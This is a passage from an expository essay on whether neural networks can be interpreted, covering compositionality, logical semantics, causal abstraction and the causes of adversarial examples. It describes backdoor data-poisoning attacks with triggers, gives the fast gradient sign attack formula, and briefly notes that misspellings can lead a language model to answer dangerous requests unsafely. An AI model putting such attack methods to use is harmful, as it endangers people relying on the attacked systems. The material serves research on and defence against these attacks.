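Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, spent decades studying how a network could combine parts while preserving them. As Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) recount in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, he agreed that symbolic systems are systematic almost automatically and that making networks systematic takes considerable ingenuity, but he thought networks could still explain systematicity.

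Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocompositional computing*, describe his method. It gives one list of numbers to each thing, such as John, and another to each role that a thing can play, such as the one who loves. Suppose the lists are:

- John: (1, 2)
- the girl: (3, 1)
- lover: (1, 1)
- loved: (1, −1)

To put John in the role of lover, we multiply each of his numbers by each of the lover role's numbers, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2. Putting the girl in the role of loved gives 3, −3, 1, −1. Adding the two results position by position gives 4, −2, 3, 1. Four units with these activations represent John loving the girl. If the girl loves John, the same procedure gives 4, 2, 3, −1.

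None of the four units stands for John, but anyone who knows the lists for the roles can work out that he is the lover. The average of the first two activations, followed by the average of the last two, represents the lover. For the activations 4, −2, 3, 1, this gives (1, 2), which represents John. Half the difference within each pair gives (3, 1), which represents the girl.

Saba objects that a combined list of numbers can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. That is true if only the total is known, but here the roles determine a single answer. Adding the verb would require a third role and longer lists, and Smolensky and colleagues say the method can encode any compositional structure. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn had ignored many connectionist attempts to represent structure.

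Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that a network like this merely implements a symbolic system. Even if they are right about psychology, this answer doesn't help Saba, because if a network implements a symbolic system, people can explain its steps in terms of that system.

The structure in the example above was designed, but Smolensky and colleagues report a case in which ordinary training produced something similar. Researchers trained a standard network to turn simple instructions into commands for an imaginary robot, so that "jump twice" became JUMP JUMP. They could closely approximate the network's internal activations as a sum of words multiplied by roles. When they took the activations for "jump twice", subtracted the part for "twice" and added the part for "thrice", the output changed to JUMP JUMP JUMP. In a longer example, they replaced five of eight words in this way, and the output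 changed from the original 13 commands to the correct 30 for the new instruction.

This is much stronger evidence than finding a unit that often responds to hubcaps, because the researchers used their interpretation to predict what would happen when they changed the activations. However, the instructions were in a tiny artificial language, and the training data covered a wide range of its possible combinations. The result shows that training can produce structure people can read, but not how often this happens in large networks.

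### New combinations

If a network has learned parts and rules for combining them, it should handle combinations it has not seen. Smolensky and colleagues tested this by training 100 networks of each of several types to copy five-digit sequences. They withheld every sequence with a 1 in first place, a 2 in second place, and so on, then checked whether the networks could copy all possible sequences. None of the older recurrent networks copied every sequence correctly, but about a third of the ordinary transformers did, as did over two thirds of the transformers that used Smolensky's method. A program with an explicit rule for copying should get every sequence right.

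Larger-scale evidence from language models counts against Saba's claim that networks always fail on examples unlike their training data. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, cite an analysis of GPT-2 in which about 67 per cent of its sentences had a grammatical structure not found in its training data. Later models could write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. But Griffiths and colleagues also report that misspellings or changes in capitalisation can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. They conclude that a gap in compositionality remains between networks and people, but that it is "smaller than ever".

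Goodale and Mascarenhas were less impressed when they re-examined a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The transformer learns made-up languages from a few examples. Some words in these languages stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. They gave it 100 new strings and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51 strings, always wrong on 25, and inconsistent on the other 24. On one type of string, it was right 62 per cent of the time when the colour it had to generalise to was green, but only 16 per cent when it was yellow. It could learn to repeat a disc between two and eight times, the range in its training data, but not once or nine times.

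These failures come from one small model, so they are weak evidence about the largest language models. But Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue more generally that even a network that never failed might not represent meaning compositionally. In a language with only four sentences (a sees a, a sees b, b sees a, and b sees b), a system could perform perfectly by storing all four as a list, without representing a, b or seeing as separate parts. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise treats Fodor and Pylyshyn's compositionality as a property of a system's representations. A high score on new sentences therefore can't show that a network's steps are meaningful. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network, as they did with the robot commands.

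### Meaning given and meaning found

Critics are right that a network's hidden units, unlike the phrases in the bank's rules, usually have no meaning given in advance, but a meaning can sometimes be found afterwards. A little algebra was enough to find one in Bollig's interview network. Results from image networks are mixed. Browne and Swift describe one unit that responds to several kinds of sports balls, and another that responds to cats, foxes and cars. They add that meanings might belong to combinations of units instead of single ones, which makes the number of places to look essentially infinite. That makes the search difficult, but it doesn't prove that no meaning exists.

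Success is not guaranteed either. A network could make accurate decisions using quantities that don't match any concept people have, alone or in combination. People could still learn which changes to the inputs would alter a decision, but they might have no better explanation of how the network reached it than the arithmetic.

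## Can a neural network be given a formal semantics?

A neural network already has a formal semantics as a function from inputs to outputs. Critics want one more like the bank's rules, in which the system's states stand for claims such as "Ana can afford the loan". Researchers have found ways to assign such claims to network states, but without further restrictions they can assign any set of claims to the same network.

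### From network states to logic

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, define what it means for a network to encode a knowledge base, a set of sentences such as the bank's rules. They call this a semantic encoding. The definition uses the terms "interpretation" and "model" as they are used in logic. An interpretation assigns true or false to each basic statement, and a model of a knowledge base is an interpretation that makes all its sentences true.

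Let A be "Ana can afford the loan" and B be "the bank approves Ana's loan". Suppose the knowledge base contains only the sentence "A and B are either both true or both false". Two of the four interpretations are models.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez give a network of two neurons that encodes this sentence. Each neuron's activation, a or b, is always 0 or 1, and the network feeds both activations back into itself at every step:

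- new a = 1 if 2 − a − 1.5·b is at least 0, and 0 otherwise
- new b = 1 if 2 − b − 1.5·a is at least 0, and 0 otherwise

If the network starts with both neurons at 0, both totals are 2, so both neurons switch to 1. Both totals are then −0.5, so both neurons switch back to 0. If only one neuron starts at 1, the totals are 1 and 0.5, so both neurons are 1 at the next step. The network therefore ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1), wherever it starts.

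To give these states a meaning, we first choose an encoding map, which assigns a set of interpretations to each state. The obvious choice is to let a stand for A and b for B, with 1 meaning true and 0 meaning false. Next, we find the states that the network settles into or keeps returning to, which here are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Finally, we combine their interpretations, in this case by putting them all in one set. This set contains the interpretations in which A and B are both true or both false, which are exactly the models of the knowledge base.

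Let M(N) be the combined set of interpretations for network N, and M(L) the set of models of knowledge base L. The network is a "neural model" of L if M(N) is not empty and every member of it is in M(L). To be a semantic encoding of L, the network must also make a sentence true throughout M(N) exactly when that sentence follows from L. A network that always settled into (1, 1) would be a neural model of our knowledge base but not an encoding of it, because "Ana can afford the loan" would be true in its only interpretation but doesn't follow from the knowledge base.

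The loan network has no feedback, so it needs slightly different treatment. A later paper, *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025), treats the relevant states of such networks as pairs of inputs and outputs. Each pair determines whether one statement is true, such as "the bank approves applicants with income 0.6 and debt 0.5". Only one interpretation agrees with every pair, and it amounts to a complete list of who gets a loan.

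That list is just the network's function written as logic. The definition also requires the encoding map to ignore hidden neurons, so the framework gives the network a logical semantics but assigns no meaning to h1 and h2.

### Equivalence without translation

Sometimes a whole class of networks corresponds to a logic. The classic example is Hopfield networks, feedback networks that settle into states where a quantity called energy is at a local minimum. They correspond to penalty logic, in which each sentence has a penalty for violating it, and the preferred interpretations are those with the lowest total penalty.

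Suppose the bank's officers disagree about Ben, who has a high income but missed eight instalments. They write "approve Ben" with a penalty of 2 and "do not approve Ben" with a penalty of 5. Approving him carries a penalty of 5 and refusing him a penalty of 2, so the preferred interpretation is that the bank refuses. For a network with one neuron v, where 1 means approve, the energy is 5v + 2(1 − v), or 3v + 2, which is lowest when v is 0.

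The constant 2 doesn't affect how the network behaves, so only the 3 remains in the network. Penalties of 1 and 4 would have produced the same network, and so would the single sentence "do not approve Ben" with a penalty of 3. Someone who had only the network could write a correct knowledge base for it without discovering that anyone had seen a reason to approve Ben.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense list two other equivalences. One links a class of graph neural networks, which process items and the connections between them, to a fragment of first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". The other links transformers to first-order logic with majority quantifiers, which express claims about more than half of a set.

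They point out that proving such a correspondence does not necessarily show how to translate a particular network. Even a successful translation might be unreadable. A sentence equivalent to a large transformer could be enormous, and its basic statements might concern numbers and positions in the text rather than anything a loan officer would recognise. Every symbol could have an exact meaning while the whole remained unintelligible, as with the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples.

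### The triviality problem

The two-neuron network encoded "both or neither" because we read 1 as true for both neurons. If we instead read 0 in the second neuron as meaning that the bank approves, the same network encodes "exactly one of A and B is true".

The problem is much worse if there are no restrictions on the encoding map. Suppose a network always settles into the same state. Odense and d'Avila Garcez point out that we can map that state to all the models of any knowledge base. The same network then encodes both the bank's lending rules and the rules of chess.

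Philosophers had already faced this problem in debates about the mind. Hilary Putnam argued that any physical system implements any automaton (a simple abstract computer) under a suitable mapping. John Searle joked that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar. If every object runs every program, saying that the brain runs a particular program explains nothing about the brain.

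One response is to restrict the map. Under the most common restriction, each basic statement gets its own neuron, and the same rule for reading activations as true or false applies to every neuron. This rules out reversing the rule for only the second neuron, but we can still reverse it for every neuron, which can also change the meaning. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means true, but "or" if 1 means false.

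This restriction also excludes too much. A knowledge base about every possible combination of income and debt contains infinitely many basic statements, and no network has enough neurons for them. A looser version uses some neurons to identify the applicant and another to give the truth value of a statement about that applicant. Odense and d'Avila Garcez also suggest requiring continuity, so that small changes in the network's state produce small changes in its interpretation.

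D'Avila Garcez and Odense look for a justification for such restrictions in philosophers' replies to Searle. Some philosophers require that a computing system's states carry information about the outside world, or that its parts be related in the same way as the parts of the computation. Others require that the computation benefit the organism. By analogy, d'Avila Garcez and Odense consider an encoding meaningful if it affects how well the network can learn its data. They admit that nobody has found general conditions for this. Their standard helps engineers choose how to build knowledge into a network, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a trained network's hidden units mean.

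### Testing an interpretation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends causal abstraction as a way to test claims about hidden units. The method starts with a proposed algorithm and checks whether changing the network's activations has the same effects as changing the algorithm's corresponding steps.

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". A circle and a square go with a triangle and a star, because the two objects in each pair are different. Some researchers thought that only a symbolic system could learn to do this in general. The obvious algorithm has three steps: decide whether the objects in the first pair match, decide whether those in the second pair match,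 and compare the two answers.

A simplified version of their example network does the task for circles (0) and squares (1):

- u1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- u2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- u3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
- u4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- y = ReLU(u1 + u2 − u3 − u4) + ReLU(u3 + u4 − u1 − u2)

The answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" otherwise. We hypothesize that u3 and u4 together hold the algorithm's result for the second pair, with equal values meaning "same". To test this, we run the network on square, square, circle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so u4 is 1, the other three units are 0, and y is 1 ("no"). Then we run it on an input whose second pair matches, such as square, circle, circle, circle, where u3 and u4 are both 0. When we copy those two values into the first run, y becomes 0, so the answer changes to "yes". The algorithm's answer also changes to "yes" if we replace its result for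 the second pair with "same".

A wrong proposal fails this test. Suppose we claim that u4 alone represents the verdict. We start with four circles, where the answer is "yes", and copy in u4 from an input whose second pair is a square and a circle. The algorithm's answer should change to "no", but the network's answer stays "yes" because u3 detects this kind of difference and u4 is 0 for that pair.

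Researchers call this copying an interchange intervention. They score a proposal by how often the network's output after an intervention matches the algorithm's. For a perfect match, translating the altered network's state into the algorithm's terms must always give the same result as altering the algorithm directly:

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

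Trained networks are rarely as tidy as this example. Geiger and colleagues report that, in earlier work, researchers could not match the algorithm's steps to groups of neurons in a network trained for this task. Researchers found a match only after rotating the space of activations, which means describing each activation pattern with new quantities, each a weighted sum of several neurons' activations.

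This method goes further than semantic encoding of inputs and outputs because it gives hidden units a meaning that can be wrong in a particular case. If u3 and u4 took unequal values for two squares, we could say the network had misrepresented the pair as different and that this explained its wrong answer, which is the kind of step a loan officer could dispute.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

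Causal abstraction also has a triviality problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task, if the map between activations and algorithm can be as complicated as we like. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

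The result is possible because, if a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's intermediate values itself. It can then set the activations so that the rest of the network produces the right output. The researcher therefore credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice, even in networks that cannot do the task. For the task with two pairs of objects, they used small three-layer networks. On untrained networks with random weights, their most complex map scored over 80 per cent. But one algorithm, which copied the first object before working out the answer, stayed at about 50 per cent with every map they tried, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

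They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first or second, and outputs the other name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size almost perfectly.

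These results create a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, they may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way, but if they allow any map, even a perfect score is uninformative.

There is some reason to favour linear maps, since each layer starts by computing weighted sums and can easily use information that a weighted sum reveals. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own ability as training progressed, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout. But linear maps sometimes did better than the network, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Geiger and colleagues also note that small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences stored the position of each symbol in a non-linear way, though they know of no similar case in a large pretrained language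 model.

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, every such network implements every algorithm, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do with inputs that nobody used to find the map. They cite research in which linear maps predicted whether a model would handle variations on a familiar task, such as checking whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in an unfamiliar currency.

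Prediction is a better restriction than linearity because it doesn't depend on a guess about how networks store information, and because a map can clearly fail it. One of Sutter and colleagues' own maps scored low when they trained it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. The map had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a step that the model used for names in general.

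### Extracting rules from a network

Instead of interpreting a network's hidden units, researchers can look for readable rules that reproduce its decisions. This is called rule extraction, and the rules' fidelity is how closely they agree with the network.

For the loan network, algebra gives rules with perfect fidelity:

- If debt is no more than income, approve if 2·income − debt is above 0.5.
- If debt is more than income, approve if 5·income − 4·debt is above 0.5.

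A much simpler rule is to approve anyone whose debt is below their income. If applicants' incomes and debts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule agrees with the network for about 91 per cent of them. Adding the condition that 2·income − debt must be above 0.5 raises the agreement to 97.5 per cent. A loan officer would be likely to write only the simplest of these rules, and might well ask why the exact ones multiply debt by four.

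A rule with high average fidelity can still be wrong for some people. An applicant with income 0.2 and debt 0.1 meets the simple rule, but the network rejects her, so giving her that rule as an explanation would mislead her.

The exact rules grow quickly with the size of the network. Each ReLU unit outputs either 0 or a positive number, and each pattern of zero and positive units can require its own formula. The loan network has two hidden units, but a network with 100 could have up to 2^100 patterns, which is a 31-digit number. Many of these might never occur, but even a tiny fraction would be too many to read.

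Fidelity also concerns only what the network decides, so rules with perfect fidelity may still not describe how it reached its decisions.

### Building logic into a network

Engineers can also start with the rules. In what d'Avila Garcez and Odense call strong encoding, they choose the weights by hand so that the network carries out a set of rules. One of their small networks happens to fit the bank's rules on repayment records. Let A be 1 if an applicant has repaid an earlier loan on time, and let B be 1 if she has paid her rent on time:

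- h = 1 if A + B − 1 is at least 0, and 0 otherwise
- good record = 1 if h − 1 is at least 0, and 0 otherwise

Chloe has never borrowed but has always paid her rent, so A is 0 and B is 1. The first total is 0, h is 1, and she has a good record. The network computes "A or B", and its hidden unit has a clear meaning.

Further training can destroy that meaning. If it changed the −1 in the first line to −1.2, the total would reach 0 only for applicants who had both repaid a loan and paid their rent. The "or" would become an "and", and Chloe would no longer have a good record, although nobody had decided to change the rule. D'Avila Garcez and Odense say there is no mathematical guarantee that training will preserve such knowledge.

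Soft encoding makes the rules part of the training instead. Suppose the bank must never both approve and refuse the same applicant, and a network gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" a probability of 0.4. If we treat these as independent, the network breaks the rule with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Adding a penalty on this probability to the loss pushes the weights towards outputs that follow the rule. If the rule conflicts with the training data, the network may compromise between them and fully satisfy neither.

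A third option is to keep the logic in a separate program. In DeepProbLog, a widely used system of this kind, a neural network recognises concepts in an image and a logic program applies rules to them. Suppose the task is to add 8 to a handwritten digit. If the network gives a probability of 0.7 that the digit is a 3 and 0.3 that it is a 5, the program gives a probability of 0.7 that the sum is 11 and 0.3 that it is 13. People can read the rule for addition, and the network's output has a name they understand, "digit".

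### Reasoning shortcuts

Systems like DeepProbLog usually learn from final answers alone, without labels for the intermediate concepts. A network can then learn concepts that satisfy the logic but do not match their names. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose a driving system has a rule to stop the car for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network outputs "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian, the car still stops. Training on the correct actions never exposes the mistake, because both concepts lead to the same action. The system's derivation will be "there is a red light, so stop", which follows from the rules. The confusion becomes dangerous if engineers later add a rule that cars may pass a red light when a police officer waves them through.

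This can happen more easily in some tasks than in others. When the system adds a digit to a known number, the correct total determines the digit, so training leaves little room for a shortcut. One driving benchmark has 21 yes-or-no concepts but only four yes-or-no actions. More than two million combinations of concepts lead to at most 16 combinations of actions, so correct actions are much weaker evidence that the concepts are correct.

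McDermott's complaint about misleading names therefore applies to hybrid systems too. Labelling the concepts directly would help, but people would then have to do the work that training on final answers was meant to avoid.

### Do hybrid systems resist attacks?

If uninterpreted hidden units make networks easy to attack, a system that reasons with named concepts should be harder to attack than an equally accurate network. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison. They trained DeepProbLog and ordinary networks on the same data, with the same image-processing component, so the systems differed only in how they got from the processed image to an answer.

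The attacks were backdoors, in which the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and gives them false labels. The trained system behaves normally until it receives an image with the trigger. An adversarial example, by contrast, fools a system without tampering with its training. Corallo and colleagues used four kinds of trigger, including a slight warping of the image and a fake reflection, and altered 10 per cent of the training examples. They repeated each experiment five times.

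They tested four tasks. In two, the system added or multiplied a handwritten digit and a known number from 0 to 9. In the third, the system identified an item of clothing that had to be compatible with a second, named item. The last was the driving benchmark with 21 concepts. The attacker could change the image but not the known number, the named item or the logic.

Corallo and colleagues predicted how well an attack would work by calculating the "reachability" of the attacker's chosen answer. This is the largest share of cases in which the logic would give that answer if the trigger always produced the same concept. If the task is multiplication, an attacker who wants the answer 0 can use a trigger that always produces 0, which works for every known number. An attacker who wants 13 cannot succeed, because no two digits multiply to 13. If the task is addition, each digit gives 13 for at most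 one known number, so the attack should work about a tenth of the time.

The table shows how often the patch attack produced the attacker's chosen answer:

| Task and chosen answer | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: 13 | 99.9% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| Multiplication: 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Multiplication: 13 | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Clothing: bag | 99.9% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
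| Clothing: T-shirt | 99.4% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| Driving: go forward | 97.9% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Driving: go forward and stop | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

The logic was a strong defence against attacks aimed at an output that contradicted it, but almost useless when the target output was consistent with it. For example, it blocked attacks that made a car's system output "go forward and stop", but not the more dangerous ones that made the car go forward when it should stop.

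The hybrid did worse when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. The patch still succeeded against it 92.6 per cent of the time, compared with 98.4 per cent against the ordinary network. The warping attack succeeded more often against the hybrid (86.4 per cent) than against the network (55.6 per cent). Multiplication was an exception, where the warping attack succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time against the network and 0.6 per cent against the hybrid. In driving, the two systems were about equally vulnerable.

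Corallo and colleagues found that images with the trigger formed a distinct cluster in the hybrid's internal activations, even when the attacker had altered only 1 per cent of the training data. The image-processing part of the system had learned the backdoor, but the logic sometimes stopped the system from producing the attacker's answer.

This suggests that meaningful intermediate values are not enough to protect a system. DeepProbLog's "digit" has a clear meaning, but attackers could still make the network output the wrong digit. In the addition task, much of the protection came from the known number, which the attacker could not change. In the driving task, which had no such trusted information, the logic blocked only contradictory actions.

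The experiments cover one hybrid system and attacks on its training data, so they do not establish how hybrids respond to adversarial examples. Corallo and colleagues cite two other hybrid systems, for recognising traffic signs and detecting events in data streams, whose designers used knowledge of the task to improve resistance to altered inputs. Those designers too chose the knowledge with the attack in mind, so any benefit may come from the particular constraints they added rather than from simply having readable concepts.

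## Why do adversarial examples exist, and is opacity to blame?

Researchers have known since 2013 that a model can be easy to fool even when people can read it completely. This counts against some critics' claim that attackers can fool neural networks *because* nobody knows what the hidden units mean. Researchers have proposed several other causes, some of which leave a smaller role for opacity.

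### The discovery

A change too small to see should not affect how a good classifier labels a photograph. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this by searching for the smallest change, in straight-line distance, that would give an image a chosen wrong label. Finding counterfactual explanations involves the same minimisation problem. It is hard to solve exactly, so they used an approximate search, which succeeded for every image they tried on every network. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked just like the originals.

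Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about half still received the right label. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Some of these changes also worked on networks they were not made for. In one case, a second network mislabelled 20 per cent of the digits altered to fool the first, but made no errors on digits with a larger amount of random noise.

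A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how the loss would change with a small increase in each input value. Using only its sign moves every value by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

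The 0.06 shift that turned the loan network's approval into a refusal follows this formula. The score rises with income and falls with debt, so the method lowers the applicant's income and raises her debt by the same amount.

### A readable model that is easy to fool

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a scorecard of 1,000 entries, each with a clear name and a value between 0 and 1. The bank adds up the 500 entries that count in an applicant's favour, subtracts the 500 that count against her, and approves her if the total is above 0. This scorecard is equivalent to a network with no hidden units in which every weight is 1 or −1.

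An applicant has a total of 4. If each entry in her favour falls by 0.01 and each entry against her rises by 0.01, every change takes 0.01 off her total. Together they take off 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, leaving her with −6, although no entry has moved by more than a hundredth of its range. If the same changes went in random directions, most would cancel out and her total would typically move by only about 0.3. Changes of 0.01 to the loan network's two inputs can move its score by at most 0.09.

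If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, changing each input by ε can shift the score by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε, and a photograph has thousands of inputs.

The bank could explain every decision on this scorecard by listing the points, and a loan officer could dispute any of them. The scorecard is still easy to fool, so a model can be vulnerable without being opaque.

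The same thing happens with real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent after an attack with ε = 0.25, which left the digits legible. This model has no hidden units whose meaning could be missing, although a critic could object that one pixel's brightness is hardly a concept and that the most damaging change looks to people unrelated to 3s and 7s. Szegedy and colleagues had also found that fooling a linear digit classifier on every image took about the same amount of change (0.062 on average) as fooling two networks with hidden layers (0.058 and 0.065).

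Goodfellow and colleagues think networks are vulnerable for the same reason the scorecard is. Engineers build them largely from linear pieces, such as ReLU, because these are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method treats the network as if it were linear, and on one digit-recognition network it produced errors 89.4 per cent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, as long as the change went in the right direction, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets among correctly labelled images.

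They also tested a network that was much less linear, because its units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2 per cent. Such networks generalise poorly, though, and attempts to train deeper versions failed.

Hidden units make a network hard to interpret, but they also make resistance to adversarial attacks possible. A linear model cannot keep its score constant around every training example and still give different examples different labels. A network with enough hidden units can, although ordinary training does not produce this resistance.

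### Features that people do not use

The linear explanation shows how tiny changes add up, but it does not say why a trained network should respond to such faint patterns in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns are useful. They call any function f from images to numbers a feature. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change δ that an attacker may make:

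- useful: the average of y·f(x) is above 0
- robustly useful: the average of the smallest possible y·f(x + δ) is above 0

Suppose ear shape scores 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while a faint texture scores 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs. An attacker who can shift each score by 0.05 can reverse the sign of the texture score but barely change the ear score. Both features predict the label perfectly on unaltered photographs, so ordinary training does not favor ear shape.

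To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary network would give it a randomly chosen label, then treated that label as correct. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original data.

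A second version of the experiment made it unlikely that the new network had relied on leftover visible clues. This version gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so that, for example, every dog was labelled "cat". Anything the network learned from the visible dogs would then lower its test score, but it still scored 43.7 per cent. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

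This would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint patterns. In line with this, the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that other kinds of adversarial example exist, and cite some that Preetum Nakkiran constructed, from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the idea that these faint patterns are useful. But the original experiment is strong evidence that at least some attacks exploit regularities in the data, which would exist whether or not anyone could interpret the network.

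### Features that share neurons

A more recent explanation depends on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. This sharing causes interference, so activating one feature slightly changes the reading for another. Suppose the reading for "cat" overlaps with 100 other features by 0.1 each. Raising each of the other features by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading for "cat", without adding anything that looks like a cat. Interference rarely matters on ordinary images because few features are active at once.

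*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a task with exactly defined correct answers. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. An attack therefore succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one, and nobody can dispute whether the result is an error.

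In this task, attacks succeeded when the network had fewer hidden units than classes, and they closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps. Giving the network one hidden unit per class removed the interference, and 1,000 attempts then produced no adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues could also control how well attacks transferred between networks by changing how the inputs were related. When the inputs were unrelated, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. The share rose to 98 per cent when the inputs had a strong pattern of occurring together and the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement.

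The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last stage of a CIFAR-10 network to two units for ten classes. They then measured how far each attack shifted the scores of classes other than the original and new labels, and compared these shifts with the overlaps between classes. The correlation was 0.89, but this network classified only 59 per cent of ordinary images correctly. With ten units, accuracy rose to 89 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

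Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 hidden units and reproduce them. The more features a network stored, the more vulnerable it was. Training on adversarial examples, in turn, made networks store fewer features. In a larger image network, they could not change the amount of superposition directly, so they tested only whether training for robustness reduced it. It appeared to do so, according to an indirect measure.

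The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a formula for such attacks does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability. The calculation for "cat" above is the scorecard calculation with features in place of inputs, and it would work for many kinds of overlap.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this explanation with the one about faint patterns. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. After training on adversarial examples, the network had dropped exactly those 70, even in cases where an ordinarily trained network kept all 100. But the weak features were only a thirtieth as strong as the others, so the result may be due in large part to how he set up the data.

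### How much a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied which images a network would confidently call a cat. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave "cat" a probability above 90 per cent, then repeated this many times to sample the whole set of such images.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of any one class vary in only about 10 independent directions, by a measure that ignores directions with little variation. The images that an ordinary network accepted as members of a class varied in about 3,060 directions, and most of them looked like noise. If the accepted images spread out in nearly every possible direction, almost any picture will be close to one that the network classifies as a cat.

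Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks. The more robust ones accepted images that varied in fewer directions, but even the best networks accepted images that varied in about 250. This is a correlation between existing networks, so it does not show that shrinking the set of accepted images would make a network robust. Only a few classes in the most robust networks, such as horse, dog and deer, produced samples that people could recognise. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had the same problem. The set of images it accepted for a string of random letters was about as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

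These explanations are mostly compatible. A network can learn faint but useful patterns, store them in overlapping form and add up small changes to them, and as a result it may well accept far too many images. None of these explanations requires the network to be impossible for people to interpret.

### The missing specification

Missing meaning could still contribute in other ways, and the strongest argument is that training leaves part of the task unspecified. Training examples give the right label for particular images but don't specify which changes to those images should make no difference. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't require the network to resist attacks.

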